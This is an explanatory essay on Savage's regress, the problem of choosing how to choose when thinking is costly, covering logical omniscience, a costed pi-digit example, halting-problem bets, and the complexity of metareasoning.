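# Savage's regress: choosing how to choose when thinking is costly or the best method is uncomputable

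## What is the regress, and what did Savage say?

Savage's regress is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. On the standard view, the agent should take the option with the highest expected utility, roughly the one that does best on average. But calculating which option that is takes time and effort, so a sensible agent will want a method of calculation whose results are worth the time and effort. Choosing such a method also takes calculation, and so does choosing a way to choose methods, and so on. If each choice can be right only after the choice above it is right, the agent never acts.

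The problem is named after Leonard Jimmie Savage, the American statistician whose 1954 version of expected utility theory is the starting point for most later discussion, but he did not discover it. Mongin (2000), in *Does Optimization Imply Rationality?*, describes it as a classic point in practical philosophy that the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle revived in 1949. Savage wrote one sentence about it in 1954 and hinted at it in 1967. The name is still fair, because the problem is most awkward for his theory and he was candid about that.

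### What the theory asks of an agent

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, the second edition of his 1954 book, describes a decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state of the world is a full description of whatever the person is uncertain about. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still in its shell, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. Using the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Using the saucer gives an omelet either way but leaves a saucer to wash.

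The expected utility of an act is the average value of its outcomes, with each outcome counting in proportion to its probability. In symbols, for an act f that leads to the consequence f(s) in state s,

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where p(s) is the probability of the state, u is the value of the consequence, and the sum runs over all the states. To put invented numbers on the omelet, let six eggs be worth 6, five eggs 5 and no omelet 0, let washing the saucer cost 0.2, and let the egg be good with probability 0.9. The bowl then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The saucer has 0.9 × 5.8 + 0.1 × 4.8 = 5.7, and throwing the egg away has 5. The cook should reach for the saucer.

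Savage laid down seven postulates on preferences between acts, and proved that a person who obeys them all chooses as though maximising expected utility under some set of probabilities and utilities. He did not assume that people have these numbers in mind. One postulate is that preferences form a consistent ranking, without cycles. Another is that changing an outcome two acts share should not change the person's preference between them. He meant the postulates mainly as a standard for people to check their own decisions against, much as they check their beliefs for contradictions.

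Using the saucer is a way of getting information, which the theory handles easily. Inspecting the egg is one more row in the table, with a known drawback, and it doesn't start a regress. The table does leave out the cook's effort in drawing it up and doing the calculations. That effort is slight for three acts and two states, but for a game of chess it is so large that nobody can finish the table.

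A decision procedure is a method for choosing an option, such as a calculation or a rule of thumb. Multiplying out the omelet table is one, and so is the rule "always use a saucer". The cost of thinking is the time, money or effort that a calculation uses up, measured in the same units as the outcome so that the agent can subtract it from the winnings. Choices fall into levels. At level 0 the agent chooses an act, at level 1 a procedure for choosing acts, at level 2 a procedure for choosing procedures, and so on.

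An agent who fully satisfied Savage's postulates would never have to spend effort on thinking. Take the statement that some remote decimal digit of pi is a 7. A state is a consistent description of the world, and the digit is the same in every consistent description. The statement therefore holds in every state or in none, so its probability is 1 or 0. The agent can't assign one tenth to each of the ten digits, as most people would. Savage says in a footnote that the person in his theory cannot be uncertain about any mathematical proposition that a proof could settle. A few pages later he adds that a person who believed everything implied by the axioms of mathematics could state the ten-thousandth digit of pi on demand. Philosophers call this assumption, that the agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows, logical omniscience. The economist Barton Lipman attributes the name to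 the logician Jaakko Hintikka in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), whose title refers to the regress.

### Savage in 1967 and in 1954

Writers on the regress usually cite a talk Savage gave in May 1967 at a Chicago meeting of the American Philosophical Association's Western Division. The talk opened a panel on personal probability, his term for one person's degree of confidence in a proposition. The journal *Philosophy of Science* printed it that December as "Difficulties in the theory of personal probability". Savage said he would skip the objections he could answer to his own satisfaction and raise the ones that puzzled him.

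One of them concerns someone who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. Savage observes that to comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, which would be a waste if the computation cost more than the prize. He attributes the problem to the postulates, which imply that people should act on the logical implications of everything they know. Then he asks whether one could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether that would entail paradox, "as I am inclined to believe but unable to demonstrate". *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について* (園, 2001) gives the full wording, with a commentary in Japanese by Shintaro Sono. Lipman uses the same passage as the epigraph to his paper but stops at the word "paradox", which leaves out Savage's admission that he had no proof.

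The passage is about the cost of thinking but does not spell out a regress. Savage does not mention a choice among methods of computing, a second level or an endless series, and he does not explain what the paradox would be. He allows that the theory may need no change and that the remedy may lie in how people try to use it, but he adds that even then the matter would need clarifying.

There are two ways to fill the gap. On the first reading, a person who includes the cost of thinking in the decision must think about how large that cost is, which has its own cost to think about, and so on without limit. The second reading needs no such series. To know in full detail what computing the digit would cost, a person may have to follow the actual computation, and will then have computed the digit by the time they confirm that it is too costly to compute. A rough estimate avoids this second problem,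 as when someone glances at a long sum and decides not to work it out. It is less clear that a rough estimate avoids the endless series, since someone has to decide how rough it may be. Either reading would give Savage his paradox, but he endorsed neither in the talk.

Savage added that the pi example understates the difficulty. Nobody can be sure of having written the ten-word telegram that suits them best. The list of possible telegrams is finite, and one can rule out vast numbers of them at once, but a friend may still suggest an obvious improvement to the one chosen. People are even unsure whether they would rather have $10 or a pair of theatre tickets. The effort of thinking therefore matters in nearly every decision, since people have to work out what they want, and not only in mathematical bets.

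The 1954 book comes closer to a regress. Its best-known pages on the subject contrast two proverbs. "Look before you leap" stands for choosing a single policy in advance that covers every contingency, and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" stands for making decisions as they arise. Savage's theory is built for the first approach. Taken to its limit, that approach would require a person to settle now, in minute detail, on a policy for the rest of life. Savage calls this "utterly ridiculous" because no human being could do anything like it, even to plan a picnic. He concludes that people should look before they leap only so far as looking doesn't take an unreasonable amount of time or other resources.

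Savage's practical advice is to carve out a small world, a simplified version of the decision with few states and few acts, and to apply the theory inside it. He says that he cannot formulate criteria for choosing the small world, and he suspects that the choice depends on judgment and experience. This is a level 1 choice, though Savage does not call it that. He remarks that people have usually made it, without saying so, before what they call the decision begins. But he does not ask what would make one choice of small world more rational than another, or how much effort it would take to find out. In these pages, then, he recognizes that looking ahead takes effort but does not raise the regress.

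A little later, Savage discusses a person who holds a brown egg and a white one, and wins a dollar by picking one that turns out to be good. Savage wants the choice to reveal which egg the person thinks is more likely to be good, so it should not depend on the size of the prize. But it might, because the person may not bother to think for a penny, while for a dollar he may think and change his mind. Savage proposes to handle this by "deliberately pretending that consideration costs the person nothing", and admits that this is far from the truth in complicated situations. He says it would be more realistic to treat calculation as an act that the person must also decide on. He had not explored the idea carefully, but he suspected that any formal attempt "leads to fruitless and endless regression", the phrase that justifies the name "Savage's regress".

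That sentence describes the regress, thirteen years before the talk about pi. It does seem to date from 1954, since Savage made only small changes for the 1972 edition, apart from additions that he made conspicuous, and this is not one of them. He never gives the steps of the regress. In 1954 he predicts a regression without saying how it would arise. In 1967 he suspects a paradox and doesn't mention regression, though he probably had the same thing in mind.

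The steps of the regress come from other writers. Mongin summarises Ryle as arguing that any rational decision criterion implies an infinite regression of decisions. This is broader than Savage's worry because it does not depend on thinking being costly or on anyone maximising anything. Mongin thinks the difficulty is most acute when rational choice means optimal choice, and his own answer depends on how the higher-level decisions affect the choice at the lowest level. The economist Sidney Winter stated the problem in 1975, and Lipman points to Winter and the earlier work he cites as evidence that it had long been familiar.

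Many economists explain imperfect choices by saying that the best action is too costly to find, so the agent instead follows the best procedure, the one that best balances the quality of the choice against the cost of making it. Lipman is suspicious of this explanation. If the agent cannot find the best action because the search is costly, why should it be any better at finding the best procedure? One can reply that the agent also chooses procedures imperfectly, using the best procedure for choosing procedures, but then the same question applies to how it finds that procedure.

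He gives a case. Someone can have $100 for certain or else a sum that depends on a 500-digit number: nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it is not. The number is there to read, so in one sense the person has all the facts. In practice there are several things to try, such as running the problem on a calculator or replacing it with an easier approximate one. The person may doubt whether the calculator can cope. There are ways of dealing with that doubt as well, for instance buying a book of algorithms or learning a new programming language, and these raise doubts of their own. For Lipman the trouble falls on the theorist as much as on the person with the number. A theorist who simply assumes how people with limited powers behave is open to the charge of making it up. One who derives their behaviour from optimality either assumes the limits away or runs into the regress. (Lipman goes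 on to argue that a single model can contain every level, so that the regress does no harm.)

### The argument in numbered premises

The version of the argument below is set out in steps so that readers can identify any they reject. It combines Savage's concern with cost, Ryle's generality and Lipman's levels.

1. An agent chooses rationally only if it takes the option with the highest expected utility among those open to it.
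2. To find that option, the agent has to run a decision procedure, and running a procedure has a cost.
3. The agent has more than one procedure to choose from, and they differ in what they cost and in how good an option they tend to deliver.
4. A choice is rational only if the agent has first, in a separate choice one level up, rationally chosen the procedure that led to it.
5. Premises 2 and 3 hold at every level, for choices among procedures as much as for choices among acts.
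6. An agent can complete only finitely many choices before it acts.
7. Therefore no agent ever chooses an act rationally.

To derive the conclusion, suppose that an agent has rationally chosen an act. By premise 2, a procedure led to that choice, and by premise 3, the agent could have used others. By premise 4, the agent must already have chosen this procedure rationally, at level 1. By premise 5, the same reasoning applies to the choice at level 1, then to the choice at level 2, and so on without end. So the agent completed infinitely many choices before acting, which premise 6 rules out.

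Hardly anyone will accept the conclusion that nobody ever chooses rationally, since people sometimes do, or at least some choose more rationally than others. The argument is therefore best read as a proof that the six premises cannot all be true, and the interesting question is which to give up.

The regress does not depend equally on all the premises. Premise 1, the demand for the best option, is hardly needed to generate it, but makes premise 4 look reasonable. An agent that spends $14 worth of effort to win $10 has not done the best it could, even if its final answer is correct, so it seems that the choice of method must meet the same standard as the choice of act. But the regress would still arise if we replaced "the highest expected utility" with any other standard that took a procedure to meet. This is why Ryle could state the point for any criterion.

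The argument depends most on premise 4, which is also the least obvious. One can accept that a rational agent should use a good procedure and still wonder why the agent must have chosen it. The argument also needs the words "first" and "separate". Without "first", the higher choices would not need to come before the act, and premise 6 would have nothing to rule out. "Separate" is needed because a single choice might otherwise cover several levels at once.

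A milder version of the argument concludes only that expected utility theory is incomplete, rather than that nobody is rational. On this view, the theory gives an agent no advice on how long to think, and each attempt to add that advice raises another question of the same kind. Economists' standard defence is that they do not claim people calculate anything, only that a theorist can describe every act that seems rational as if it resulted from optimising. Mongin distinguishes optimising as a rule for the agent from optimising as a rule for the person who builds the model, and holds that the regress, properly formulated, counts against both. The case for this is easy to see in Lipman's terms, since a theorist who writes down the costs over which the agent optimises has to stop at some level and needs a reason for stopping there.

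### The price of a digit

An example with invented figures shows how the levels pile up. An agent will receive $10 if it names a certain remote digit of pi. It values money in proportion to the amount, so dollars can stand in for utility. It has no idea what the digit is, and a guess, which is right one time in ten, is worth $1. (In Savage's theory this is already irregular, since one tenth is not an allowable probability for a digit of pi. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied to the 1967 talk with an attempt to make room for such probabilities.)

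The agent can also compute the digit, which costs either $4 or $14 with equal probability. The agent does not know which it will be. Computing therefore yields either a $6 gain or a $4 loss, an average gain of $1. At level 1, guessing and computing are equally good.

The agent would do better if it knew the cost beforehand. If the cost were $4, it would compute and net $6. If the cost were $14, it would guess and expect $1. The average is $3.50, so learning the cost first is worth up to $2.50. This is a level 2 inquiry because it helps the agent choose between procedures.

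Suppose the inquiry also costs either $0.50 or $4.50, again with even chances. The average cost is $2.50, exactly what the inquiry was worth, so an agent that pays without knowing the price expects only $1, the same as from guessing. It does better if it finds out the price first. If the price is $0.50, the agent inquires and expects $3.50 − $0.50 = $3. If the price is $4.50, it guesses and expects $1. That averages $2, so finding out the price is worth up to $1.

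Suppose finding that out costs either nothing or $2, with equal probability. The average cost again cancels the gain. Checking the cost first would again help, because the agent could take the step only when it is free, expecting $2, and otherwise fall back on its guess, expecting $1. That averages $1.50, so that check is worth up to $0.50.

| Level | What the agent would find out | What finding out costs | Gain over guessing, before that cost |
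|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The digit | $4 or $14 | $9.00 |
| 2 | The cost of computing the digit | $0.50 or $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 3 | The cost of the level 2 inquiry | $0 or $2 | $1.00 |
| 4 | The cost of the level 3 inquiry | Unknown | $0.50 |

The last column follows a simple rule. Suppose an inquiry would be worth g dollars if it were free, and its price is equally likely to be a low a or a high b, which average g. An agent that knows the price will go ahead at a, gaining g − a, and decline at b, gaining nothing. Knowing the price is therefore worth ½(g − a), which is at most half of g because a cannot be negative. If the pattern continues, the gain is under a cent six levels above the last row.

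So the stakes seem to dwindle to nothing as the agent moves up the series. Someone who could see the whole series could also tell that, whichever row the agent starts from, it pays on average exactly what the inquiry is worth and ends up expecting $1. The agent might as well guess at once, since no amount of thinking about thinking will do better on average.

The agent cannot survey the series, however. The prices and their odds are given in the example, but an agent in a real bet would have to work out for itself that the gains shrink, and how fast. That takes more thinking, and the agent does not know how much. It could try to work out whether that thinking is worth doing, but this would take thinking too.

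The shrinking also depends on the figures, because the halving comes from the even chances. Suppose that computing the digit is free in 99 cases out of 100 and costs $900 in the remaining case. The average cost is still $9, so computing without checking the cost is still no better than guessing, but checking it first is now worth 0.99 × $9 = $8.91. If the costs at higher levels were even more lopsided, the gains would level off well above zero. Such costs are plausible, since a search that usually ends quickly may occasionally take a very long time.

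Even where the gains do shrink, premise 4 requires a rational choice at every level, including those where only a penny is at stake. "Stop when less than a penny is at stake" is a sensible rule, but it is also a decision procedure, and "stop when less than a dime is at stake" is a rival to it, so by the premises the agent must have chosen between them. One may well reply that an error of a penny does not matter, meaning that a choice can be rational without being quite the best, or without resting on a further choice. That may be right, but it denies premise 1 or premise 4, and showing that the gains shrink is not enough to justify denying either.

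The regress would end if the agent knew the cost of the next check. If it knew that the level 4 check cost 20 cents, it would pay, expect $1.50 − $0.20 = $1.30, and have no reason to consider a higher level. Real agents often seem to be in this position, as when someone sees at a glance that working out a sum would take ten minutes. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that such estimates always take some thinking, or can never be trusted without a further check. Stated this way, the premise looks less secure than it did in the list.

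### Two series that resemble it

Philosophers discuss at least two other endless hierarchies in rational choice that are easy to confuse with this one. One concerns probabilities about probabilities. A person may be unsure whether a bent coin lands heads half the time or seven times in ten, and may assign a probability to each. She may then be unsure of those probabilities and assign probabilities to them too. For a bet on the next toss, however, the layers average into a single probability. If she considers 0.5 and 0.7 equally likely, her probability of heads is 0.6, and any finite number of further layers averages out in the same way. Writing down another layer may be tedious, but the effort doesn't count as a loss in this problem.

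The other hierarchy comes from uncertainty about which theory of choice is correct. Someone may be 70 per cent confident in expected utility theory and 30 per cent confident in a rival that lets a cautious agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. If the two theories differ on whether to do something, this person needs a rule for choosing under that uncertainty. There is more than one such rule, so they may also be unsure which rule is correct and need a further rule to handle that. At every step the doubt is about how one ought to choose, not about the effort of working out what a given rule implies.

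An agent that can do every calculation instantly and without effort already knows the digit of pi. Premise 2 is false of it, so Savage's regress never starts, which fits Lipman's remark that a perfectly rational agent has no uncertainty of this kind to resolve. The agent can still be unsure how the coin is bent, because logic does not settle the shape of a coin. It can also be unsure whether expected utility is the right standard, unless the right standard can be proved. Conversely, an ordinary person might have no doubts about the coin or expected utility theory and would still have to decide whether a long sum was worth doing.

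## What if the best procedure cannot be computed at all?

Known programs produce the digits of pi in order and eventually reach any given one. A remote digit may take more computation than it is worth, but the amount is finite, so the agent only has to weigh it against the value of knowing the digit. Other choices are harder, and some of them change the regress itself.

An intractable problem is one that a program can solve, but only with work that grows too fast as the problem gets larger. One example is the knapsack problem, in which each item has a weight and a value, and the packer wants the most valuable load within a weight limit. Ten items allow 1,024 possible loads, and each extra item doubles that number. Some methods avoid checking every load, but nobody has found one that is fast in every case.

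In *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski (2018) criticise Savage using the standard classification of computational problems. A problem is in the class P if some program solves every instance of size n in at most k·n^c steps, for fixed numbers k and c. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. An NP-hard problem, such as finding the best load for a knapsack, is at least as hard as anything in NP. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lies outside P, so the intractability of NP-hard problems is only a widely shared assumption.

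Bossaerts and colleagues target Savage's first postulate, which requires a person to rank every available act. A shopper choosing among sets of ten goods has 1,024 sets to rank. They say this could take 102,247,563 comparisons, but that figure is the number of ways to rank ten things with ties allowed. The 1,024 sets make 523,776 pairs to compare. Ranking every set is still impractical in a real shop, since an American supermarket stocks over 40,000 items. Bossaerts and colleagues also reject the economists' defence that people only choose "as if" they had done the calculation. They argue that anyone whose choices match the solution to an intractable problem has somehow solved it.

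A problem is uncomputable if no single program can solve every case of it correctly, however much time or money is spent. An agent that looks for the best procedure may be looking for something that does not exist.

### A bet on whether a program stops

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at the first multiple of 7 finishes almost at once. Nobody knows whether a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards, and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes, would ever finish. The halting problem is to determine, for any program, whether it finishes. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved, in slightly different terms, that no program can do this.

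The proof assumes that such a program, the Tester, exists and uses it to build another, the Contrary. The Contrary reads the text of a program, uses the Tester to check whether that program would halt when run on its own text, and then does the opposite. It runs forever if the Tester's output is "halts", and stops if the output is "runs forever". When the Contrary is run on its own text, either output is wrong, so the Tester cannot exist. Running a program is enough to confirm that it halts, if it does, but waiting can never confirm that it runs forever.

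Suppose someone offers an agent $1 for correctly saying whether a given program halts. A perfect maximiser of expected utility is logically omniscient, so it wins the dollar. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by offering it the same bet on any program and noting its answer. No program can solve the halting problem, so no program is a perfect maximiser of expected utility in every decision it might face.

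No program could reproduce the certainties of Savage's person even if that person were certain only of what a proof could settle. Suppose an agent is certain of exactly what its axioms prove, and the axioms prove nothing false about programs. The agent will then be certain of halting for exactly the programs that halt, because a record of the run is a proof, so its certainties would solve the halting problem. This holds even though the agent might lose some bets, since for any given list of axioms, some programs run forever without the axioms proving it.

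No single program can find the best act in every case, but the right answer to any single bet is still computable. Consider one program that only prints "yes" and another that only prints "no". One of them gives the best answer about the search through the even numbers, though nobody knows which. Likewise, for any single choice among finitely many acts, some trivial program outputs the best one. For any finite list of such choices, some program stores all the best answers in a table. A person who will make only finitely many decisions could therefore, in principle, follow a program that gets them all right. But picking that program out from all the other trivial ones is a level 1 choice, and it is as hard as the original decisions.

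### How much of the theory a program can satisfy

Savage's result that anyone who obeys his postulates chooses as though maximising expected utility is a representation theorem. An older one, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, covers gambles whose chances are known. In *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, Lopez-Wild (2024) asks when a program could compute the utilities. He calls a gamble simple if it has finitely many outcomes, drawn from a standard list, with fractions as their chances. Suppose that the agent's preferences satisfy the usual axioms and vary continuously, and that for any simple gamble a program can list everything the agent likes more and everything the agent likes less. Then a program can compute the agent's utilities from the preferences alone. In *Computable Qualitative Probability*, Lopez-Wild proves a similar result for probabilities,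 which a program can recover from judgments about which of two events is more likely.

The theorem does not cover an agent that always wins halting bets, since no program could list that agent's preferences. A computable utility function also does not always settle a choice. A program can calculate the expected utilities of two gambles to any number of decimal places, but if they are exactly equal, it may never be able to declare a tie. The agent can stop at some decimal place and take either gamble, but that requires choosing the decimal place.

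Savage's own theorem can yield a probability that no program can compute. According to *On rereading Savage* (2021), his postulates yield a unique probability that is finitely additive and non-atomic. Finitely additive means that the probabilities of non-overlapping events add up when there are finitely many events, but perhaps not when there are infinitely many. Non-atomic means that any event with positive probability splits into smaller events that also have positive probability. Lopez-Wild proves in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* (2026) that, in most settings statisticians use, no program can compute a probability for which additivity fails for infinitely many events.

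These two results together rule out some of Savage's agents. Let the states be the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. A single number cannot be split, so each has probability 0, but together they have probability 1. Additivity therefore fails in the infinite case, and no program can compute the probabilities. To see why, suppose a program reads the description of a set piece by piece. It must give a first estimate at some point, say when it has read only that the set contains every number up to a million. The set may still contain all the numbers, with probability 1, or only the first million, with probability 0.

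The result depends on how the program receives the set. If the input specified that the set was finite, the program could answer 0 immediately. Lopez-Wild leaves to future work a computable version of Savage's theorem, which would provide utilities and probabilities together.

### Why there may be no best program

If no program is perfect, the agent might try to choose the best of the imperfect ones. Number all the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. Someone will draw program i with probability 1/2^i and pay $1 for a correct answer to whether it halts. The agent must hand over a program A in advance to answer whichever question comes up. If running A costs nothing, its expected winnings in dollars are

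V(A) = Σ 1/2^i, summed over every i that A answers correctly.

A must give a wrong answer or no answer to infinitely many questions. If it failed on only finitely many, someone could add a table of the right answers to those, and the resulting program would solve the halting problem. For any question i on which A fails, adding one line with the correct answer produces a program that wins 1/2^i dollars more on average. The new program also fails on some questions and can be improved the same way, so there is no best program. A table of correct answers to the first ten questions is worth more than 99.9 cents, and longer tables come closer to a dollar, but no program is worth the full dollar.

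In the original regress, the agent could not justify its choice of procedure, but a best procedure might still have existed. Here, no best program exists. If rationality means choosing the procedure with the highest expected utility, then no choice of program is rational, and moving to a higher level of the regress doesn't help.

The agent could settle for a program that is nearly as good as possible. One exists for any margin, but no general method can find it. Suppose a program could take any margin and return a procedure whose value is within that margin of a dollar. Missing question i costs 1/2^i dollars, so a procedure that falls short of a dollar by less than this must answer question i correctly. One could then find out whether program i halts by requesting such a procedure and asking it question i, which would again solve the halting problem.

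The argument depends on an endless supply of questions and free storage. Suppose each character of a program costs a hundredth of a cent. A program of more than 10,000 characters then costs more than it can win. There are only finitely many programs of 10,000 characters or fewer, so one of them is the best, or several tie. Savage's regress starts because thinking uses resources, but here charging for one of those resources guarantees that a best procedure exists, though not that we can find it.

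Game theorists have found the same difficulty in games that two players repeat forever. Nachbar and Zame (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, first consider players that are finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every automaton's strategy has a best reply that an automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can work out which reply that is. A Turing machine, the standard model of a computer with unlimited memory, can always work it out. So a player needs a more powerful machine to choose a strategy (level 1) than to play it (level 0). Nachbar and Zame prove that making everyone a Turing machine does not remove this mismatch when players give later rounds less weight. In many games, including the repeated prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best reply that a Turing machine can play. According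 to *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Knoblauch had proved the same in 1994 for players who care about their long-run average payoff, but the best reply is easy to compute in games with a fixed number of rounds.

Lopez-Wild argues that rationality doesn't require real agents to meet a standard that no program can meet. On this view, an agent doesn't have to answer every halting question. The argument is less helpful for choosing a program, because whichever one the agent adopts, it could have adopted a better one.

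### Problems with no fastest program

The computer scientist Manuel Blum showed in 1967 that there may be no best program even among those that are always right. His speed-up theorem implies that some computable problems have no fastest program, even approximately. For any computable amount of speed-up, say from 2^t steps to t, Blum constructs a problem such that, for every program that solves it, another program solves it that much faster on all but finitely many inputs. A third program is faster than the second by the same amount, and so on.

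The theorem doesn't show that everyday problems are like this. Blum built his problems for the proof, and the faster program may be longer, or slower on the finitely many exceptions. An agent that only meets inputs up to a certain size may never benefit from the speed-up. The difficulty is also less severe where answers are quick to check, because Levin's universal search, which divides its time among all programs, comes within a constant factor of the fastest. But where the theorem does apply, an agent can know that a faster program exists without knowing how to find it. Blum showed in 1971 that no general method turns a program for a given problem into one that is much faster on all but finitely many inputs.

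### Making the search finite

A real machine has limited memory and time. If its programs can be at most L bits long and take at most T steps per decision, there are finitely many of them, and one is the best that the machine can run in its environment. That program is the standard used in work on bounded optimality. In principle, the agent can try every such program.

To score the candidates' answers to halting questions, the agent must still know which programs halt, and limiting the candidates' length does not provide that knowledge. The questions need a limit too, such as "does this program halt within a million steps?", which anyone can answer by running the program for that many steps.

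Even then, the search is enormous. There are 2^100, or roughly 1.3 × 10^30, programs exactly 100 bits long, which is about a dozen characters of text. If each may run for a million steps and the agent's computer performs 10^18 steps a second, trying every program on a single question would take about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. Ten more bits would multiply the time by about a thousand.

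Limiting the length and running time of programs thus makes the problem computable but intractable. It also brings back the original regress, since an agent that can spare only a million steps for a decision can't complete this search and must choose a faster way to look for a program.

### How hard it is to decide what to think about

Perhaps the agent can do better than trying everything by reasoning about which calculations to perform and when to stop, which is called metareasoning. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) examines three metareasoning problems for an agent with a fixed deadline.

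In one of them, a newspaper has five hours to plan its delivery routes in three cities. Its planning program finds better routes the longer it runs, and the newspaper knows exactly how much each hour spent on each city would save. With five hours, it can save at most 2.5 units, for instance by giving three hours to the first city and two to the second. With six hours, it should give all six to the third city and save 4, so one more hour changes the whole schedule. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this kind of scheduling is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP.

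Conitzer and Sandholm's proof converts a knapsack problem into a problem of scheduling planning time. An item of weight c and value v becomes a city where the first c steps of planning save nothing and each of the next v steps saves one unit. These unproductive first steps make the problem hard. If each further step saves no more than the one before, a known method finds the best schedule quickly. Conitzer and Sandholm think that returns usually diminish, but not throughout, since many programs need time to set up. They also note that their proof doesn't rule out methods that are fast when the numbers involved are small.

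Another of their problems is deciding which options to examine. In their example, a robot can dig for gold, silver or copper, each at a different site, but has time to test only some of the sites. It should test for silver first, then for gold if the silver is there and for copper if it is not. Finding the best first test is NP-hard, even if each option allows at most one test with two possible results and the only values are −1, 0 and 1.

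In their last problem, an agent must choose tests to identify its situation. For example, a robot has reached a gap in the floor that may be a staircase, a hole or a canyon, and acting on a wrong guess would destroy the robot. If it has time for only one test, it should check whether it is indoors. If it has time for two, it should first drop an object into the gap and use the result to choose the second test. Choosing the tests is NP-hard even if the true situation fixes the result of every test. If the same situation can give different results at random, the problem is PSPACE-hard, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a program can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists generally expect such problems to be harder than those in NP.

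These results concern cases where a deadline limits thinking. Conitzer and Sandholm leave open Savage's case, in which thinking itself reduces the payoff, and they list "meta-metareasoning" as a subject for later work.

*Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin and co-authors, 2015) does account for the cost of thinking. Its agent tries to reach a goal in an uncertain world at the lowest expected cost. At each step, the agent either acts on its current plan or runs its planning program for one more step while the world carries on, like a Mars rover that plans its route as a sandstorm approaches. The paper treats the choice between thinking and acting as a second planning problem, whose states combine the state of the world with the internal state of the planner. Solving this second problem takes at most polynomially longer than running the planner to the end. For the class of planning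 problems studied, metareasoning is P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems in P.

This is compatible with the NP-hardness results because the problems are different. Lin and co-authors give the agent a single planner, so the agent never has to divide its time among many calculations, and they count every state the planner passes through as part of the problem.

Lin and co-authors call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical", even though the problem is in P. It takes appreciably more computation than the planning it is meant to regulate, so the agent must decide how to divide its time between the two. That is a meta-metareasoning problem, and they conclude that it leads to an infinite regress of problems that take ever more computation. Their method of setting up the choice also runs the planner to the end, by which time the agent already has the plan, much like working out a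 digit of pi to learn whether it is worth working out. The method also assumes that the agent knows in advance how its planner will behave.

They instead use an approximation in which the agent estimates the benefit of one more step of thinking as though that step would be its last. It repeats the estimate at every step, so it can still go on thinking. In simulations, this beat every simpler rule they tried in a world where the starting plan cost about ten times as much as the best one. It did little good in a world where winds blew the agent away from its goal while it thought. There, planning for one to three steps and then setting off was close to the best policy.

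### Hard problems with easy cases

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no program solves every instance of an NP-hard problem quickly, but a program may still be fast on nearly all the instances that an agent meets. Similarly, although the halting problem is undecidable in general, it is easy to tell that many ordinary programs halt. Bossaerts and colleagues write that the hardest instances of several well-known problems cluster in a narrow range. They add that little is known about which instances people meet in daily life, though many of the real-world instances that researchers have examined are hard.

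In one experiment, people had up to five minutes to choose the best load for a knapsack from 10 to 12 items. A simple rule is to pack the items with the most value for their weight first. The experimenters graded each instance by how many items someone had to pick correctly before this rule could complete the best load. About 77 per cent of participants solved the easiest instances, where the rule needed no items picked in advance. About 7 per cent solved the hardest, where someone had to pick the right four items first.

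Participants also put more effort into the harder instances, although they almost never used the full five minutes. They evidently adjusted how long they thought without first solving a metareasoning problem exactly. The experiment does not show that they stopped at the best time, and on the hardest instances most of them stopped without finding the best load.

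## Can probability theory allow for the cost of thinking?

The people packing knapsacks in that experiment did not know which load was best, even though the weights and values they were given determined the answer. Savage's theory does not allow for this kind of ignorance. Anyone who wants to add the cost of thinking to the theory must first explain how a person can be unsure of something that follows from what they already know.

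### Why calculation seems worthless

Savage's person is logically omniscient because Savage treats an event as a set of states, which makes every mathematical truth the same event, the set of all states. Omniscience is therefore not a separate axiom that one could delete.

The value of a calculation is how much better the agent expects to do after it than now. An agent already certain of a digit of pi would place the same bet before and after calculating it, so the calculation has zero value and any cost makes it a loss.

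One common defence of the axioms is a betting argument by the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A bookie posts prices at which he will buy or sell tickets. His prices are incoherent if a gambler can combine finitely many bets to make a profit in every state. De Finetti proved that prices are coherent exactly when they are expected values under some probability. Suppose the bookie sells ten $1 tickets, one for each possible value of the sixth decimal of pi, at 10 cents each. The digit is 2, so a gambler who buys the ticket on 2 gains 90 cents in every state, even though the prices look sensible. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, conclude that any estimate of the digit other than 2 is incoherent. This is a weaker criticism of the bookie than usual, because the gambler has to know the digit to find the profit. If the bookie had charged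 10 cents each for tickets on heads and on tails, anyone could have found the profit by adding up the prices.

Ignorance of pi also affects ordinary gambles. Seidenfeld and his co-authors imagine a statistician who knows that pi begins 3.14159 but not the next digit. Someone will pick a point at random inside a circle, and she wants the probability that it lands in a square whose corners touch the circle. If the radius is r, the square has area 2r² and the circle πr², so the probability is 2/π. She knows enough digits of pi to work out that this begins 0.6366 and that the next digit is 1 or 2. She can't tell whether 63.662 cents is a good price for a ticket that pays $1 if the point lands in the square. If she knew the sixth decimal of pi, she could tell that the ticket is overpriced, but only by 23 cents if the price and prize were both a million times larger.

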